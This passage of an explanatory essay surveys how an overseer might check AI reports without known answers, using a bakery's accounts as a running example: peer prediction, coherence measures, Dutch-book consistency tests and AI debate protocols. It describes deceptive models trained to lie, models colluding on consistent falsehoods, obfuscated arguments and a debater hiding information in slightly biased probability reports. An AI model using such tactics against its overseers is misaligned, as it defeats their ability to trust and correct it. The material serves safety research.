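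Giving more weight to better judges doesn't seem to solve this. Kohli tried established methods of doing so, and they closed at most 11 per cent of the gap between the real panel and an independent one, even with access to the correct answers. The overseer also can't measure the overlap from agreement alone, because two models that are always right agree on everything, and so do two that always make the same mistakes. All of these researchers counted errors against answers they had from elsewhere. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to estimate how accurate the judges are and which mistakes they share. For the bakery, that would mean looking up some real sales figures before deciding how much to trust three matching answers.

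### Rewarding answers that predict other answers

Economists have studied a related problem, which is how to get honest answers from people when nobody can check them. One solution is peer prediction, which pays each person according to how well her answer helps to predict what others will say. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, adapted it to language models. An expert, which can be a very small model, estimates how probable one model's answer is, first without and then with another model's answer in view. The second model's score is

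log P(other answer | this answer) − log P(other answer).

Suppose seeing one model answer "£7,000" raises the expert's probability that another will give the same answer from 0.1 to 0.5. The first model scores log 5, or about 1.6. It would have scored 0 if its answer had left the probability at 0.1, and about −0.7 if its answer had lowered the probability to 0.05. The method doesn't require knowing the correct answer, and even a true answer scores 0 if it doesn't change the expert's probability.

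If all the models and experts have the same expectations about how answers go together, honest answering is provably an equilibrium, meaning that no model can expect a higher score by lying while the others stay honest. No other equilibrium gives a higher expected score. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that identical expectations are unrealistic, but prove that an approximate version of the result holds when there are many models and experts and their expectations come from the same population.

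Their experiments used about 37,000 questions from 85 fields. They trained a model with 8 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network, on 50,000 deceptive answers, then retrained it to prefer answers with higher peer prediction scores. This restored most of the accuracy it had lost, although the expert had only 135 million parameters. Asking a model with 7 billion parameters to judge the answers directly worked less well. A separate test measured how well each method identified deceptive models. Direct judges did worse than guessing when the deceptive model was 5 to 20 times their size, while peer prediction still worked when the deceptive model was more than 100 times the expert's size.

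These results are impressive for a method that compares answers only with other answers, but they probably depend a good deal on the other models' honesty. The training experiment used four copies of the same model, and the researchers instructed only one to deceive. The other three gave the expert mostly sincere answers to predict. The main theorems cover a model that lies while the rest are honest, and Qiu and colleagues leave collusion among models to further research. If all the models consistently swapped "paid" and "unpaid" and the expert came to expect it, their answers would predict one another just as well as before.

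Even without collusion, the guarantee covers only whether a model reports the answer it actually arrives at. Several models that all took "paid" to mean "sent" could answer honestly and earn high scores because their answers helped predict one another, even though the customers still owed the money.

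## Is a more coherent account more likely to be true?

A report is more coherent when its claims fit together better. If coherence is a guide to truth, a more coherent report should be more probable than a less coherent one, at least when both come from equally trustworthy sources. To test this, philosophers first needed a way to measure coherence.

### Two measures

For two claims A and B, two of the simplest measures are

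overlap = P(A and B) / P(A or B)

Shogenji's measure = P(A and B) / (P(A) × P(B)).

Overlap is the share of cases in which both claims are true, among those in which at least one is true. It ranges from 0 to 1. Tomoji Shogenji's 1999 measure divides how often both claims are true by how often both would be true if they were independent. A score above 1 means that each claim makes the other more probable.

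In *The Impossibility of Coherence*, Olsson (2005) compares the two measures on pairs of witness statements. Suppose again that there are ten equally likely suspects.

| What the two witnesses say | Probability that both are right | Overlap | Shogenji's measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Smith"; "Smith" | 0.1 | 1 | 10 |
| "Smith, Jones or Brown"; "Smith, Jones or Brown" | 0.3 | 1 | 3.3 |
| "Smith, Jones or Brown"; "Smith, Green or White" | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1.1 |

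The probability that both statements are true would be a poor measure of coherence, because it is the same for the top and bottom pairs even though only the top pair agree. Overlap gives every complete agreement a score of 1, while Shogenji's measure gives a higher score when the witnesses agree on something more specific. Olsson suggests that overlap measures how well claims agree, and that Shogenji's measure reflects how striking their agreement is.

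The measures can also rank two cases in opposite orders. Hartmann and Trpin (2023), in *Why Coherence Matters*, imagine a party that Mr A will attend with probability 0.9. Ms B avoids him, so she comes with probability 0.9 if he stays away but only 0.6 if he is there. At another party, he comes with probability 0.1, and she likes him, so she comes with probability 0.5 if he is there and 0.1 if he isn't. Two witnesses report that both of them came. Overlap is higher for the first party (0.55 against 0.26), simply because both people are likely to attend. Shogenji's measure is higher for the second (3.6 against 0.95), which is surely the better answer, because at the first party each person's attendance makes the other's less likely. Hartmann and Trpin propose a compromise that divides the actual overlap by the overlap the claims would have if they were unrelated. Philosophers have proposed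 many other measures but have not agreed on one.

### Tweety the penguin

Peter Klein and Ted Warfield argued in 1994 that greater coherence does not make a story more likely to be true, because people often make a story more coherent by adding claims to it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates their argument with an animal called Tweety. Jane says that Tweety is a bird and Carl says that Tweety can't fly, two claims that fit together badly. Then Rick says that Tweety is a penguin, which explains how both could be true. But the three claims together can't be more probable than the first two alone.

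Suppose that Tweety is one of 1,000 animals in a wildlife park and is equally likely to be any of them. Of these animals, 300 are birds, 600 can't fly, and 15 are flightless birds, 10 of which are penguins. Adding Rick's claim that Tweety is a penguin lowers the probability of the story from 1.5 per cent to 1 per cent. Yet Shogenji's measure, extended to three claims in the obvious way, rises from 0.08 to 5.6. Overlap falls slightly. Adding a claim can never raise it, which is why many philosophers gave up on it.

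Luc Bovens and Olsson replied in 2002 that Klein and Warfield had left out the evidence. Three people have reported these claims, and what matters is how probable the claims are given those reports. Suppose that each report is independent of the others and ten times as likely if it is true as if it is false. Given Jane's and Carl's reports, the probability that Tweety is a flightless bird is 15 per cent. Given all three reports, the probability that Tweety is a flightless bird and a penguin is 52 per cent, so the longer story is now much more probable than the shorter one.

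This is a good reply if Rick's report is evidence of what Tweety was. If he would have said "penguin" whatever Tweety was, his report is not evidence, the probability of the three claims together is only 10 per cent, and Klein and Warfield are right. The bakery's overseer could easily be in this position. Suppose she notices a £12,000 payment to an unknown supplier, and the AI adds a note saying it was for an emergency oven repair. The note makes the report more coherent, but if the AI would have written something like it whatever the payment was for, she has only acquired another claim that might be false.

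### Why no measure always works

Klein and Warfield's argument failed, but others soon proved stronger results. A measure of coherence is truth-conducive if, other things equal, a higher score means a higher probability of truth. The theorems show that no measure of the usual kind is truth-conducive, even under favourable conditions where the sources are independent and each has some initial credibility.

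Bovens and Stephan Hartmann published the first such theorem in 2003. Bovens and Hartmann (2006), in *An Impossibility Result for Coherence Rankings*, restate it with a short numerical proof. They define the reliability of a source as

r = 1 − P(report | claim false) / P(report | claim true),

so a report that is ten times as likely if true has a reliability of 0.9, and a worthless one has a reliability of 0. If n equally reliable sources each make one claim, and aᵢ is the prior probability that exactly i of the claims are false, then

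P(all true | reports) = a₀ / [a₀ + a₁(1 − r) + a₂(1 − r)² + … + aₙ(1 − r)ⁿ].

Suppose that three people make claims about the bakery's flour and three others make claims about its wages. Before anyone reports anything, the probabilities are these:

| Claims | All true | One false | Two false | All false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flour | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| Wages | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.05 |

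After the reports, the probability that all three claims are true depends on how reliable the sources are:

| Reliability of every source | Flour claims all true | Wages claims all true |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| 0.8 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 | 0.65 |

When sources are very reliable, two mistakes at once are unlikely, so the main danger is a single false claim, which the flour claims are more exposed to. Two mistakes become a real possibility when sources are poor, and the wages claims are far more exposed to those. The ranking reverses at a reliability of 0.8.

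A measure of coherence depends only on how probable the claims and their combinations were beforehand, so its ranking of flour and wages can't change with the reliability of the sources. If it ranks the flour claims as more coherent, it is wrong when reliability is 0.9, and if it ranks the wages claims as more coherent, it is wrong when reliability is 0.5. Bovens and Hartmann hold fixed both the reliability of the sources and the prior probability that all the claims are true, which is 0.05 for each set. Holding these fixed is enough to make the existing measures work for sets of two claims, but not for sets of three or more.

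Bovens and Hartmann conclude that some pairs of sets of claims can't be ranked by coherence. Olsson objects that a measure could avoid the problem by giving both sets the same score. This may not work under Bovens and Hartmann's definition, which requires a set that is at least as coherent as another to be at least as probable. Equally coherent sets would then have to be equally probable.

Olsson's own theorem, also from 2005, concerns the simplest case, in which two witnesses say exactly the same thing. Each witness is either perfectly reliable or picks an answer at random, and r is now the probability that she is reliable. If h is the prior probability of what they say, then after both have spoken it becomes

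[h + r(1 − h)]² / [h + r²(1 − h)].

The table compares a case with ten suspects and a case with two.

| Chance that each witness is reliable | Suspects | Shogenji's measure | Probability of guilt after both accuse Smith | Chance that each witness is reliable, given that they agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 10 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 2 | 0.60 | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 10 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
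| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 0.90 | 0.60 |

Agreement on one suspect out of ten is more surprising than agreement on one out of two, so it is better evidence that the witnesses are reliable. But Smith's guilt was also less probable to begin with. Which effect is stronger depends on r. As h increases, the final probability falls until h = r/(1 + r) and then rises. Given two prior probabilities below one half, Olsson can choose r so that both lie on the falling part of the curve or both on the rising part, which makes either case the more probable one. He then extends the argument to higher priors. Any measure that gives different scores to different cases of complete agreement will therefore sometimes rank them wrongly. Overlap avoids this only because it gives them all a score of 1, so it doesn't indicate which is more probable.

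Olsson holds fixed the chance that the witnesses are reliable, but not the prior probability, h, of what they say. He thinks the prior is too closely tied to coherence to count as one of the "other things" in "other things being equal". In his example, Shogenji's measure of coherence is 1/h.

### What coherence is still good for

One way to resist the theorems is to hold more things equal. Igor Douven and Wouter Meijs, among others, have disputed the conditions that Bovens, Hartmann and Olsson chose. Their objection is fair, since nobody has shown that those conditions are the only reasonable ones. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, however, a philosopher who holds enough things fixed will make coherence truth-conducive by definition. Holding more things fixed would also be of little use to an overseer, who has to compare reports that differ in many ways at once.

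Another reply is that a rule of thumb can be useful without always being right. Staffan Angere found in computer simulations that, for almost every established measure of coherence, the more coherent of two sets is usually also the more probable. In *Coherence as a heuristic* (Angere, 2008), he reports that when people know very little, the measures are about equally good, and prior probability alone does just as well. So a coherence measure's success in such cases doesn't show that coherence adds anything to what someone already thought likely.

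Hartmann and Trpin tested how well four overlap-type measures, including their own, could distinguish sets of true claims from sets containing a falsehood. They generated random worlds and random claims about them, and scored the measures on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. All four did better than guessing, but even the best averaged only in the low 0.7s across all the settings. Because fairy tales can be coherent too, they also required that a true piece of evidence support each claim, although the claim itself could be false. Their result thus applies to claims that already have some connection to the facts, and an overseer who has only the AI's report can't assume that the report's claims have such a connection.

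Coherence may also be evidence that the sources are reliable. In the table above, the witnesses are always more likely to be reliable in the case with the higher Shogenji score, even where Smith's guilt is less probable. Olsson and Stefan Schubert pointed out in 2007 that, for some measures and a standard type of case, greater coherence makes reliability more probable. Schubert later proved that no measure has this property in general.

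William Roche showed that if we assume a set of claims is coherent, each claim in it becomes more probable. This connects coherence with truth, but the result would hold even if a claim's probability rose only from 1 per cent to 2 per cent, and Roche thinks it should give coherentists little comfort.

Lydia McGrew asks how well the reports fit a hypothesis, rather than how well they fit each other. When the bakery's owner wondered about August, lower deposits and lower flour use both supported the hypothesis of a slump. If the evidence as a whole supports a hypothesis, and every piece contributes, McGrew counts it as coherent with that hypothesis, and this kind of coherence makes the hypothesis more probable. McGrew's approach is probably the most useful for an overseer, who may care more about whether the bakery is solvent than about whether every line in the accounts is right. But it is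 a method for using evidence the overseer already has. If the AI made up both the deposits and the flour figures, they give the overseer no reason to believe there was a slump.

Coherence can also help people decide which evidence to distrust, with mixed results. In 2011, physicists doubted a measurement of neutrinos travelling faster than light because it conflicted with relativity, and the cause turned out to be a faulty cable. But after Robert Millikan published a slightly wrong value for the electron's charge in 1913, scientists spent decades playing down better measurements that disagreed with his. Trpin and Justin, in *Coherence as a Constraint on Scientific Inquiry*, simulated learners who reject any evidence that would make their beliefs less coherent. Their beliefs ended up more accurate when much of the evidence was wrong at random. When there was little noise, or the evidence was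 biased in one direction, rejecting evidence this way led them away from the truth. An informed overseer who dismisses whatever doesn't fit would be safest with an AI that often made careless mistakes, and least safe with one that had consistently misled her from the start.

### Incoherence always means an error

Checking coherence is still useful, because incoherence proves that something is wrong. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.7 to the claim that a customer has paid and 0.5 to the claim that he hasn't. The two should add up to 1 but add up to 1.2, so at least one of them must be off by 0.1 or more. The overseer can be certain of this without looking at any invoices, but she doesn't know which figure is wrong, and both could be off by much more.

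If the model treats its probabilities as fair prices for bets, someone can sell it one ticket for 70p that pays £1 if the customer has paid, and another for 50p that pays £1 if he hasn't. The seller takes £1.20 and pays out £1 either way. A set of bets that guarantees a profit is called a Dutch book. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that one exists if and only if the probabilities are incoherent.

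*Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) measures incoherence by the largest guaranteed profit per pound staked. In the example it is 10p, because the two tickets together stake £2 and earn 20p. This figure is also the smallest that the model's largest error could be. A profit of 0.1 means that, whatever the correct probabilities are, at least one of the model's is off by 0.1 or more.

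Repairing an incoherence improves accuracy only slightly. If the model changes 0.7 and 0.5 to 0.6 and 0.4, its squared errors add up to 0.32 instead of 0.34 if the customer has paid, and to 0.72 instead of 0.74 if he hasn't. Someone who looked at the bank statement could reduce the error almost to zero.

### Consistency tests of AI models

Researchers have used inconsistencies to find mistakes when they don't know the right answers. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) found clear inconsistencies in a chess program's evaluations of positions, in GPT-4's forecasts, and in models that predicted human rights violations and made bail decisions. The chess program rarely gave contradictory evaluations of ordinary positions, but a deliberate search found many more contradictions.

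*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) measured the consistency of models' forecasts with ten kinds of check. One requires a claim to be no more probable than anything it implies. Another requires the probability of A, multiplied by the probability of B given A, to equal the probability of both. The more consistent forecasters also tended to be more accurate. Results on the conditional probability checks had a correlation of over 0.9 with accuracy, while some other checks were little use for predicting it. But when Paleka and colleagues adjusted a model's forecasts to remove the contradictions, the forecasts became more consistent only on the checks used for the adjustment, and they became no more accurate.

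Andrews and Sarkar tested 15 more recent models on forecasts of share prices. They chose 14 related events, such as the next day's return falling within a certain range, and asked about each in a separate session. The average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. Accuracy varied much less, with Brier scores (the average squared error of a forecast) ranging from 0.197 to 0.216. The two rankings were still very similar, with a correlation of 0.91.

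They also found that GPT-OSS-120B's incoherence almost disappeared when they gave it all 14 questions at once. An AI that writes a whole report in one go has the same opportunity to make its figures fit, so an overseer would learn more by asking related questions in separate sessions. Repeating a question would not help much, since 95 per cent of the model's answers were identical all five times. Telling the model the company's name and showing it a news headline about the company made its forecasts less coherent, so giving a model more information about the world can make its answers fit together less well. Irrelevant remarks, such as that the user's phone battery was at 70 per cent, also made its forecasts less coherent.

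Changing the wording of a question can also expose contradictions. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) includes a test of whether a model gives an event the same probability under different descriptions. In *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, Dragonevskiy (2026) found that models with up to 7 billion parameters were nearly coherent when the question format stayed the same, but bets across different formats could earn a guaranteed profit of up to 0.15. He explains how ordinary training could produce this. Suppose that half of the training text comes from an author who asserts a claim and half from one who denies it, and that a question's style indicates the right author 80 per cent of the time. A model that predicts the text as well as possible will give the claim a probability of 0.8 in one style and 0.2 in the other.

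A model can pass all of these tests and still be badly wrong. Andrews and Sarkar point out that a forecaster who is certain that every share will rise by exactly 150 per cent is perfectly coherent. They also observed the correlation between coherence and accuracy only in the models they tested, and it might not hold if developers rewarded models for coherence itself. When Dragonevskiy trained models to avoid Dutch books, the one with 7 billion parameters became almost perfectly coherent, but also almost certain of most of its answers. He concludes that part of its apparent coherence was misplaced confidence, and that the training did nothing to stop models from inventing facts.

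## What connects the judge of an AI debate to the facts?

A contradiction doesn't show an overseer where the mistake in a report is, and a careful liar avoids contradictions. Debate gives a second AI system a reason to look for the mistake. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes a game in which two systems take turns making short statements, and a human judge then decides which of them told her the most useful true things. One system wins only if the other loses. The proposal depends on the claim that lying in this game is harder than refuting a lie.

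### Forty or thirty-six

Suppose that in another year the bakery's eight product lines brought in 3, 5, 4, 6, 2, 7, 5 and 4 thousand pounds, a total of £36,000. This time the overseer has no total from the bank. One debater claims that sales were £40,000, and the other says £36,000. The overseer asks each debater how much of its total came from each half of the ledger, picks a half on which they disagree, and repeats the process on that half.

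| Split | They agree on | They disagree on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | lines 1–4: 18 | lines 5–8: 22 or 18 |
| 2 | lines 7–8: 9 | lines 5–6: 13 or 9 |
| 3 | line 5: 2 | line 6: 11 or 7 |

The judge looks up the sixth line in the till records and finds £7,000, so the debater who claimed £40,000 loses. If the ledger had a million lines, splitting it in half 20 times would narrow the dispute to one line, and she would need to check only that line.

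Coherence helps to locate a lie, because the halves must add up to the total. A debater with a false total has to give a false figure for at least one half, then for at least one quarter, and finally for a single line. Spreading the extra £4,000 over several lines doesn't help the debater, because its opponent needs to expose only one of them. But the arithmetic only traces the lie to a line, and the overseer still has to check that line against the facts. If she can't, she has one account in which 18, 2, 11 and 9 make 40, and another in which 18, 2, 7 and 9 make 36. Both are coherent, so the isolation and alternative-systems objections apply just as they did before the debate.

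Irving and colleagues accept this condition. Debaters may show the judge small parts of the evidence, but debate works only if those parts can't be faked, and two debaters can't usefully argue about a coin toss if nobody shows the judge the coin. In their small test, the debaters saw a handwritten digit and the judge, an image-recognition program, did not. The debaters took turns revealing real pixels. With six pixels chosen at random, the program identified 59.4 per cent of the digits. When an honest and a lying debater chose the pixels, the honest one won 88.9 per cent of the time, but only 74.4 per cent if the liar didn't have to name its digit in advance. Making the liar commit to a digit helped the honest debater a good deal, but the judge saw real pixels in both cases.

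After her single look, the overseer accepts the figures on the seven unchecked lines because both debaters gave them. Competition makes it less likely that they are both lying, since either could win by exposing the other. But it doesn't protect her if both have misread line 1 in the same way, because the debate would never reach that line. Different AI models often make the same mistakes.

### Where the argument stops

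Debate is also a way to deal with the regress of reasons. The full case for an answer is a huge tree of arguments, objections and replies, and a debate follows one path through it. In an example from Irving and colleagues, Alice recommends Alaska for a holiday and Bob recommends Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an express service takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one side no longer expects to change the judge's mind. If both debaters are strong, one path is evidence about the whole tree, just as one game of Go is evidence about which of two professionals is better.

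An argument that ends this way stops at a premise nobody present disputes, as ordinary conversations do, and that premise can be false. If neither debater knows that the express service closed last month, the judge will send the traveller to Bali. In the mathematical version of debate, the path instead ends at a claim that the judge can settle correctly by herself. This structure is foundationalist because the last claim has support of its own, and the rules of the debate carry that support back to the original answer.

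The mathematical version replaces the judge with an algorithm H that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the question. Working alone, H can answer the questions in the class P. If someone offers it a solution to check, it can settle those in the larger class NP. Each further round of argument and reply extends its reach. A debater has a winning case for question q if

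∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = yes.

The first debater has an opening statement that leaves it an answer to any reply, and so on until H, the judge, says yes. If the number of statements can grow polynomially with the size of the question, perfect debaters can lead H to the right answer on every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

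One such problem is counting the primes below an enormous number. As with the ledger, the debaters keep halving the range until they disagree about a single number, and H tests whether that number is prime. H can do this with arithmetic alone, but the overseer can't calculate what the bakery sold. Debate can greatly extend what a judge can check, but for questions about the bakery, she must already be able to check something about the bakery.

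### Asking the oracle

The 2018 theorem assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) removes this assumption for the honest debater, who needs little more computation than the task itself requires, even against an opponent with no limits. In one version, a debater writes out every step of its work, the other points to a step it considers wrong, and the judge checks only that step. The debaters and the judge can also question separate copies of a debater that can't communicate with one another. A dishonest debater's copies then have to give consistent answers without knowing what the others have said.

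Brown-Cohen and his co-authors represent human judgment as an oracle, a black box that answers any question put to it. The oracle can also stand for search results or readings from a camera or sensor, so it could include a call to the bakery's bank. For work that people could in principle check step by step, the number of questions the judge has to ask the oracle doesn't grow with the length of the work. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) addresses a related problem, how few bits of a debate the judge has to read.

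The number of questions can be constant but still large. When the oracle's answers vary, as people's opinions do, the number depends on K, which limits how much a change in those answers can affect the final result. Even with K equal to 1, the published protocol uses about 20 million answers to settle one disputed step. Proofs like this usually aren't optimized to keep such numbers low, so a practical version might need far fewer.

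A debate can satisfy the same theorem whether it ends with a bank statement or with people's opinions of a document, so the theorem doesn't establish that the oracle's answers match the facts. As Zhang and colleagues point out, these analyses treat human judgments as defining what is correct. In one of the 2023 examples, a debater reviews research on whether caffeine helps students learn. It leaves out one study, estimating a 3/4 probability that a person would find a clear flaw in that study. If its opponent objects, the question goes to a group of raters, and the debater wins if the share who see the flaw is close enough to 3/4, whether or not the raters are right about the study.

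Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open what happens if the oracle answers some questions wrongly. Zhang and colleagues allow for human mistakes in their protocol for reviewing a single AI's claim. The protocol accepts the claim only after a series of successful checks, so longer reviews catch more false claims but also reject more true ones. If a person has an independent 1 per cent chance of making a mistake on each check, and any mistake makes a true claim fail, a true claim will pass 100 checks only about 37 per cent of the time.

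Once the debaters are trained, nobody needs to consult the human oracle. The 2023 proposal is to trust one model's answer as long as the other model doesn't object, so any human check on that answer has to come from what the two models learned about people's judgments during training.

### A flaw that nobody can find

In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano describe debates from 2020 in which people argued about physics questions in front of human judges. The researchers found remedies for several dishonest tactics. For instance, when a debater made true statements that were misleading together, the opponent could dispute the inference from them. But the researchers had no remedy for what they called obfuscated arguments, which are long arguments for a false conclusion in which only a few steps are wrong and neither debater knows which ones.

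Their simplest example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. The honest debater uses a quick test to show that it isn't prime. The dishonest one picks a number X and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false, but can't say which without doing much of the work of finding the factors. Barnes and Christiano don't expect this trick to defeat debate, since the honest debater might persuade a judge that testing for primes is much easier than finding factors. But they thought similar arguments were possible for every physics question they had been studying.

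The ledger debate worked because the honest debater knew every entry. If it had known only that the true total was £36,000, it could have been sure that a ledger adding up to £40,000 was wrong without knowing which half to dispute. With only eight lines, the overseer could check them all. In an argument with 1,000 steps and one flaw, checking 100 steps at random would find the flaw only 10 per cent of the time. She can't reject every long argument, because the honest debater may need one. Almost every step she checks in an obfuscated argument will be right, as every step in an honest one is.

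A debater can construct an obfuscated argument without knowing where it fails. In Barnes and Christiano's description, the dishonest debater keeps choosing plausible subclaims that are probably true if its answer is right and about 50 per cent likely to be true if it is wrong. If the answer is wrong, about half of these subclaims will be false, and together they make the false answer easy to defend. Schlick's storyteller knew that he was telling a fairy tale, but this debater can produce a coherent falsehood while sincerely saying that it considers each step fairly likely.

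### Arguments that can survive an error

One response is to let the honest side win without finding the flaw. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give the two debaters different jobs:

1. The prover breaks its claim into subclaims.
2. The estimator says how probable it thinks the subclaims are, separately and in combination.
3. The prover picks a subclaim, says whether its probability is too high or too low, and breaks it into further subclaims.
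4. After a fixed number of rounds, human judgment settles the last claim. The prover gains if it was right about the direction of the estimator's error, and it gains more the larger the error was.

Suppose that one of ten subclaims is false and neither side can tell which. The estimator gives each a probability of 0.9. The subclaim the prover picks is probably true, and in that case the estimator is off by only 0.1. If the prover hides the flaw among ten more subclaims in the next round, the error will be about 0.01. The prover can gain very little this way, even though nobody has found the flaw.

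Before the last round, the prover earns points by finding where the estimator's new probabilities disagree with its earlier ones. This tests coherence, much like looking for a Dutch book. Only the last round compares a probability with human judgment, and it also has the most points at stake.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an estimator with somewhat more computing power than the prover can, on average, keep a dishonest prover from profiting. An honest prover can win if it can answer the subclaims and its argument is stable. An argument is ρ-stable if its conclusion has a probability of at most ρ × ε of being wrong whenever each subclaim has a probability of at most ε of being wrong. For example, if two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, a sixth of all the studies would have to be wrong before the majority disappeared. The probability of that is at most 4 × ε, so ρ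 is 4. The first published version of the theorem was mistaken because it defined stability in terms of conditional probabilities. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, who then joined the project, found and corrected the error.

The claim that every line of a ledger is right is as unstable as an argument can be. One wrong line makes it false, so ρ equals the number of lines. The protocol may reject such a claim even when it is true, which its designers accept as a loss of usefulness rather than safety. Accounts contain many claims of this kind, so the loss could be considerable. The overseer might do better to ask whether most customers have paid, or whether sales were at least £30,000.

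Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, found a simpler protocol for the same kinds of problem. Suppose a debater claims that a majority of 99 papers support some assumption, and lists 66 that it says do. If the claim is false, at most 49 papers support the assumption, so at least 17 of the 66 are falsely listed. An opponent who picks one of the 66 at random has a better than one in four chance of exposing the lie. If the debater had listed only 50 papers, a single false one would be enough to overturn the majority, and the opponent could win just by pointing out that the argument was fragile. The opponent needs to understand how the argument fits together, but doesn't have to know which papers are falsely listed.

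If each subclaim rests on further subclaims, the opponent makes a random choice at each level. With ρ equal to 4 and three levels, a single debate catches a false claim with a probability of at least (1/4)³, or 1 in 64. About 190 repetitions, each ending with one human judgment, raise this to 95 per cent. Checking every final subclaim could take as many as 99³, or 970,299, judgments. The new protocol therefore needs far fewer human judgments, and its guarantee covers each question, whereas the 2025 guarantee holds only on average.

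Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if it uses human judgment only to answer questions. When ρ is at least 4 at every step of a three-level argument and all the final questions are different, the opponent and the judge together need at least 58 answers to be right 95 per cent of the time. This holds however well the opponent argues and whatever the other debater tells them.

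### When all the judges are wrong

The theorems take the answers to these last questions as given. In 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) published a sketch of a safety case, a structured argument that an AI system is safe to use in a particular setting. In the sketch, a company has trained an AI system through debate and uses it for AI research in an offline data centre. The argument compares debate with an imaginary process M, which would produce every possible argument and counterargument and have simulated human judges decide the outcome of every path through them. M would take far too much computation to run, but a good debate protocol, free of obfuscated arguments, should give nearly the same answers. The safety case must then show that M's answers are true, and whether they are depends partly on the judges.

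UK AISI assumes "good human input", meaning that judges reward correct answers reliably enough. Random mistakes should average out over training, but systematic ones won't, so a developer would have to show that people's judgments contain limited systematic error and that the model simulating them adds little more. In mathematics, researchers can compare judges' verdicts with known answers, but judges who do well there may do worse elsewhere. For questions without known answers, researchers can look for familiar biases and check whether the verdicts seem reasonable, but they may share the judges' blind spots. The institute doesn't yet know how much systematic error would be acceptable, and it calls the overall argument not that strong with current techniques.

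M could go wrong even if every judge was right about her question, because a debater might use a word differently in different branches of an argument. In one branch, the debater could show that ten customers have "paid", meaning that the bakery has sent them invoices. In another, it could show that "paid" invoices count as income, using the word in its ordinary sense. A judge who sees only the end of one branch will find nothing wrong. Questioning separate copies of the debater could expose the change in meaning, but prover-estimator debate doesn't include this step.

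Judges can also share a false theory. Suppose all debates about physics had gone to judges who believed Newton. M would have given Newtonian answers, and a debater who had discovered relativity would have lost to one who told the judges what they expected to hear. Irving and colleagues discuss a milder version of this problem, belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether one already accepts its conclusion. One of their suggestions is to take a majority vote among several judges, but a vote won't help if all the judges believe the same false theory.

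A defender of debate can reply that people often know roughly where their theories have been tested. By 1859 astronomers knew that Mercury's orbit didn't quite fit Newton's theory, more than half a century before Einstein explained why. A debater could argue that a question lies outside the range where the judges' theory is reliable, and the judges could decline to answer it. This seems sensible when people can safely leave the question open. It would help less if they were competing with someone who already had the better theory, or in parts of philosophy with no agreed way to test a theory's limits.

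Each wrong verdict may also lead to several wrong answers in training. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* that most theories of debate assume the debaters already know how the judge decides. In their model, the debaters have to learn this from her verdicts, and they never find out whether an answer was true. When a learner instead sees a label after every guess and k of the labels are wrong, established methods can keep the number of mistakes to about k in the long run. With debate, on some problems a learner needs to make only d mistakes if the judge is perfect, but k wrong verdicts force every learner to make a number of mistakes proportional to d × k. If d is 10, then 20 wrong verdicts could cause 200 wrong answers, give or take a constant factor. This is a worst case, and training on ordinary questions may well go better.

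Lechner and colleagues also found problems that competing debaters can't learn to solve, but that cooperating debaters can learn to solve after a fixed number of mistakes. But the cooperating debaters are trying to find the right answer together, and an overseer can't assume that the systems she is checking are doing the same. If she rewarded both debaters for seeming honest, they could agree on a consistent set of lies, which is why Irving and his co-authors wanted the debaters to compete.

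### The unsafe bridge

A debate can reach the right verdict by honest means and still leave the judge with a false impression. In *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) imagine a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. One debater proves that it is, but selects evidence that also suggests poor maintenance caused the damage. The other debater has no reason to object, because the judge isn't deciding what caused the damage. In the bakery's case, a debater could show that the accounts contain errors by pointing only to entries the owner typed in himself. The overseer would be right to reject the accounts, but she might wrongly conclude that the AI had made no mistakes.

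Holland and colleagues analyse the 2023 protocol for uncertain judgments, in which one debater reports a probability at every step. The debater can convey other information by making all its reports slightly too high or slightly too low. Small enough changes hardly affect its chance of winning, because each report stays within the margin of error that the judge allows. But the information they carry grows at least in proportion to the number of steps times the square of the change, until the whole message has been sent. By that formula, a change one tenth as large could carry as much information over a hundred times as many steps.

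This theorem measures how much the debate reveals about the hidden subject, not whether the judge ends up believing something false. In the cases it covers, the extra information is true, and the concern may be that the debater leaks a secret. But a debater that can pass on true information this way could presumably pass on false information too.

As a partial remedy, Holland and colleagues let the opponent challenge the average error over a run of recent steps. Averaging over 100 steps can reveal a constant bias about one tenth as large as the smallest one a single step would reveal. With this check, an unbiased debater defending a true claim wins at least 3 times in 5, while one with a large enough constant bias wins at most 1 time in 150. The judge has to do more work, comparing a whole run of reports with the oracle's answers. It is less clear how to apply the remedy to the bridge, where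 each piece of evidence is accurate and the bias lies in which pieces the debater chooses. To notice that bias, the judge would have to know what else the debater could have shown her.

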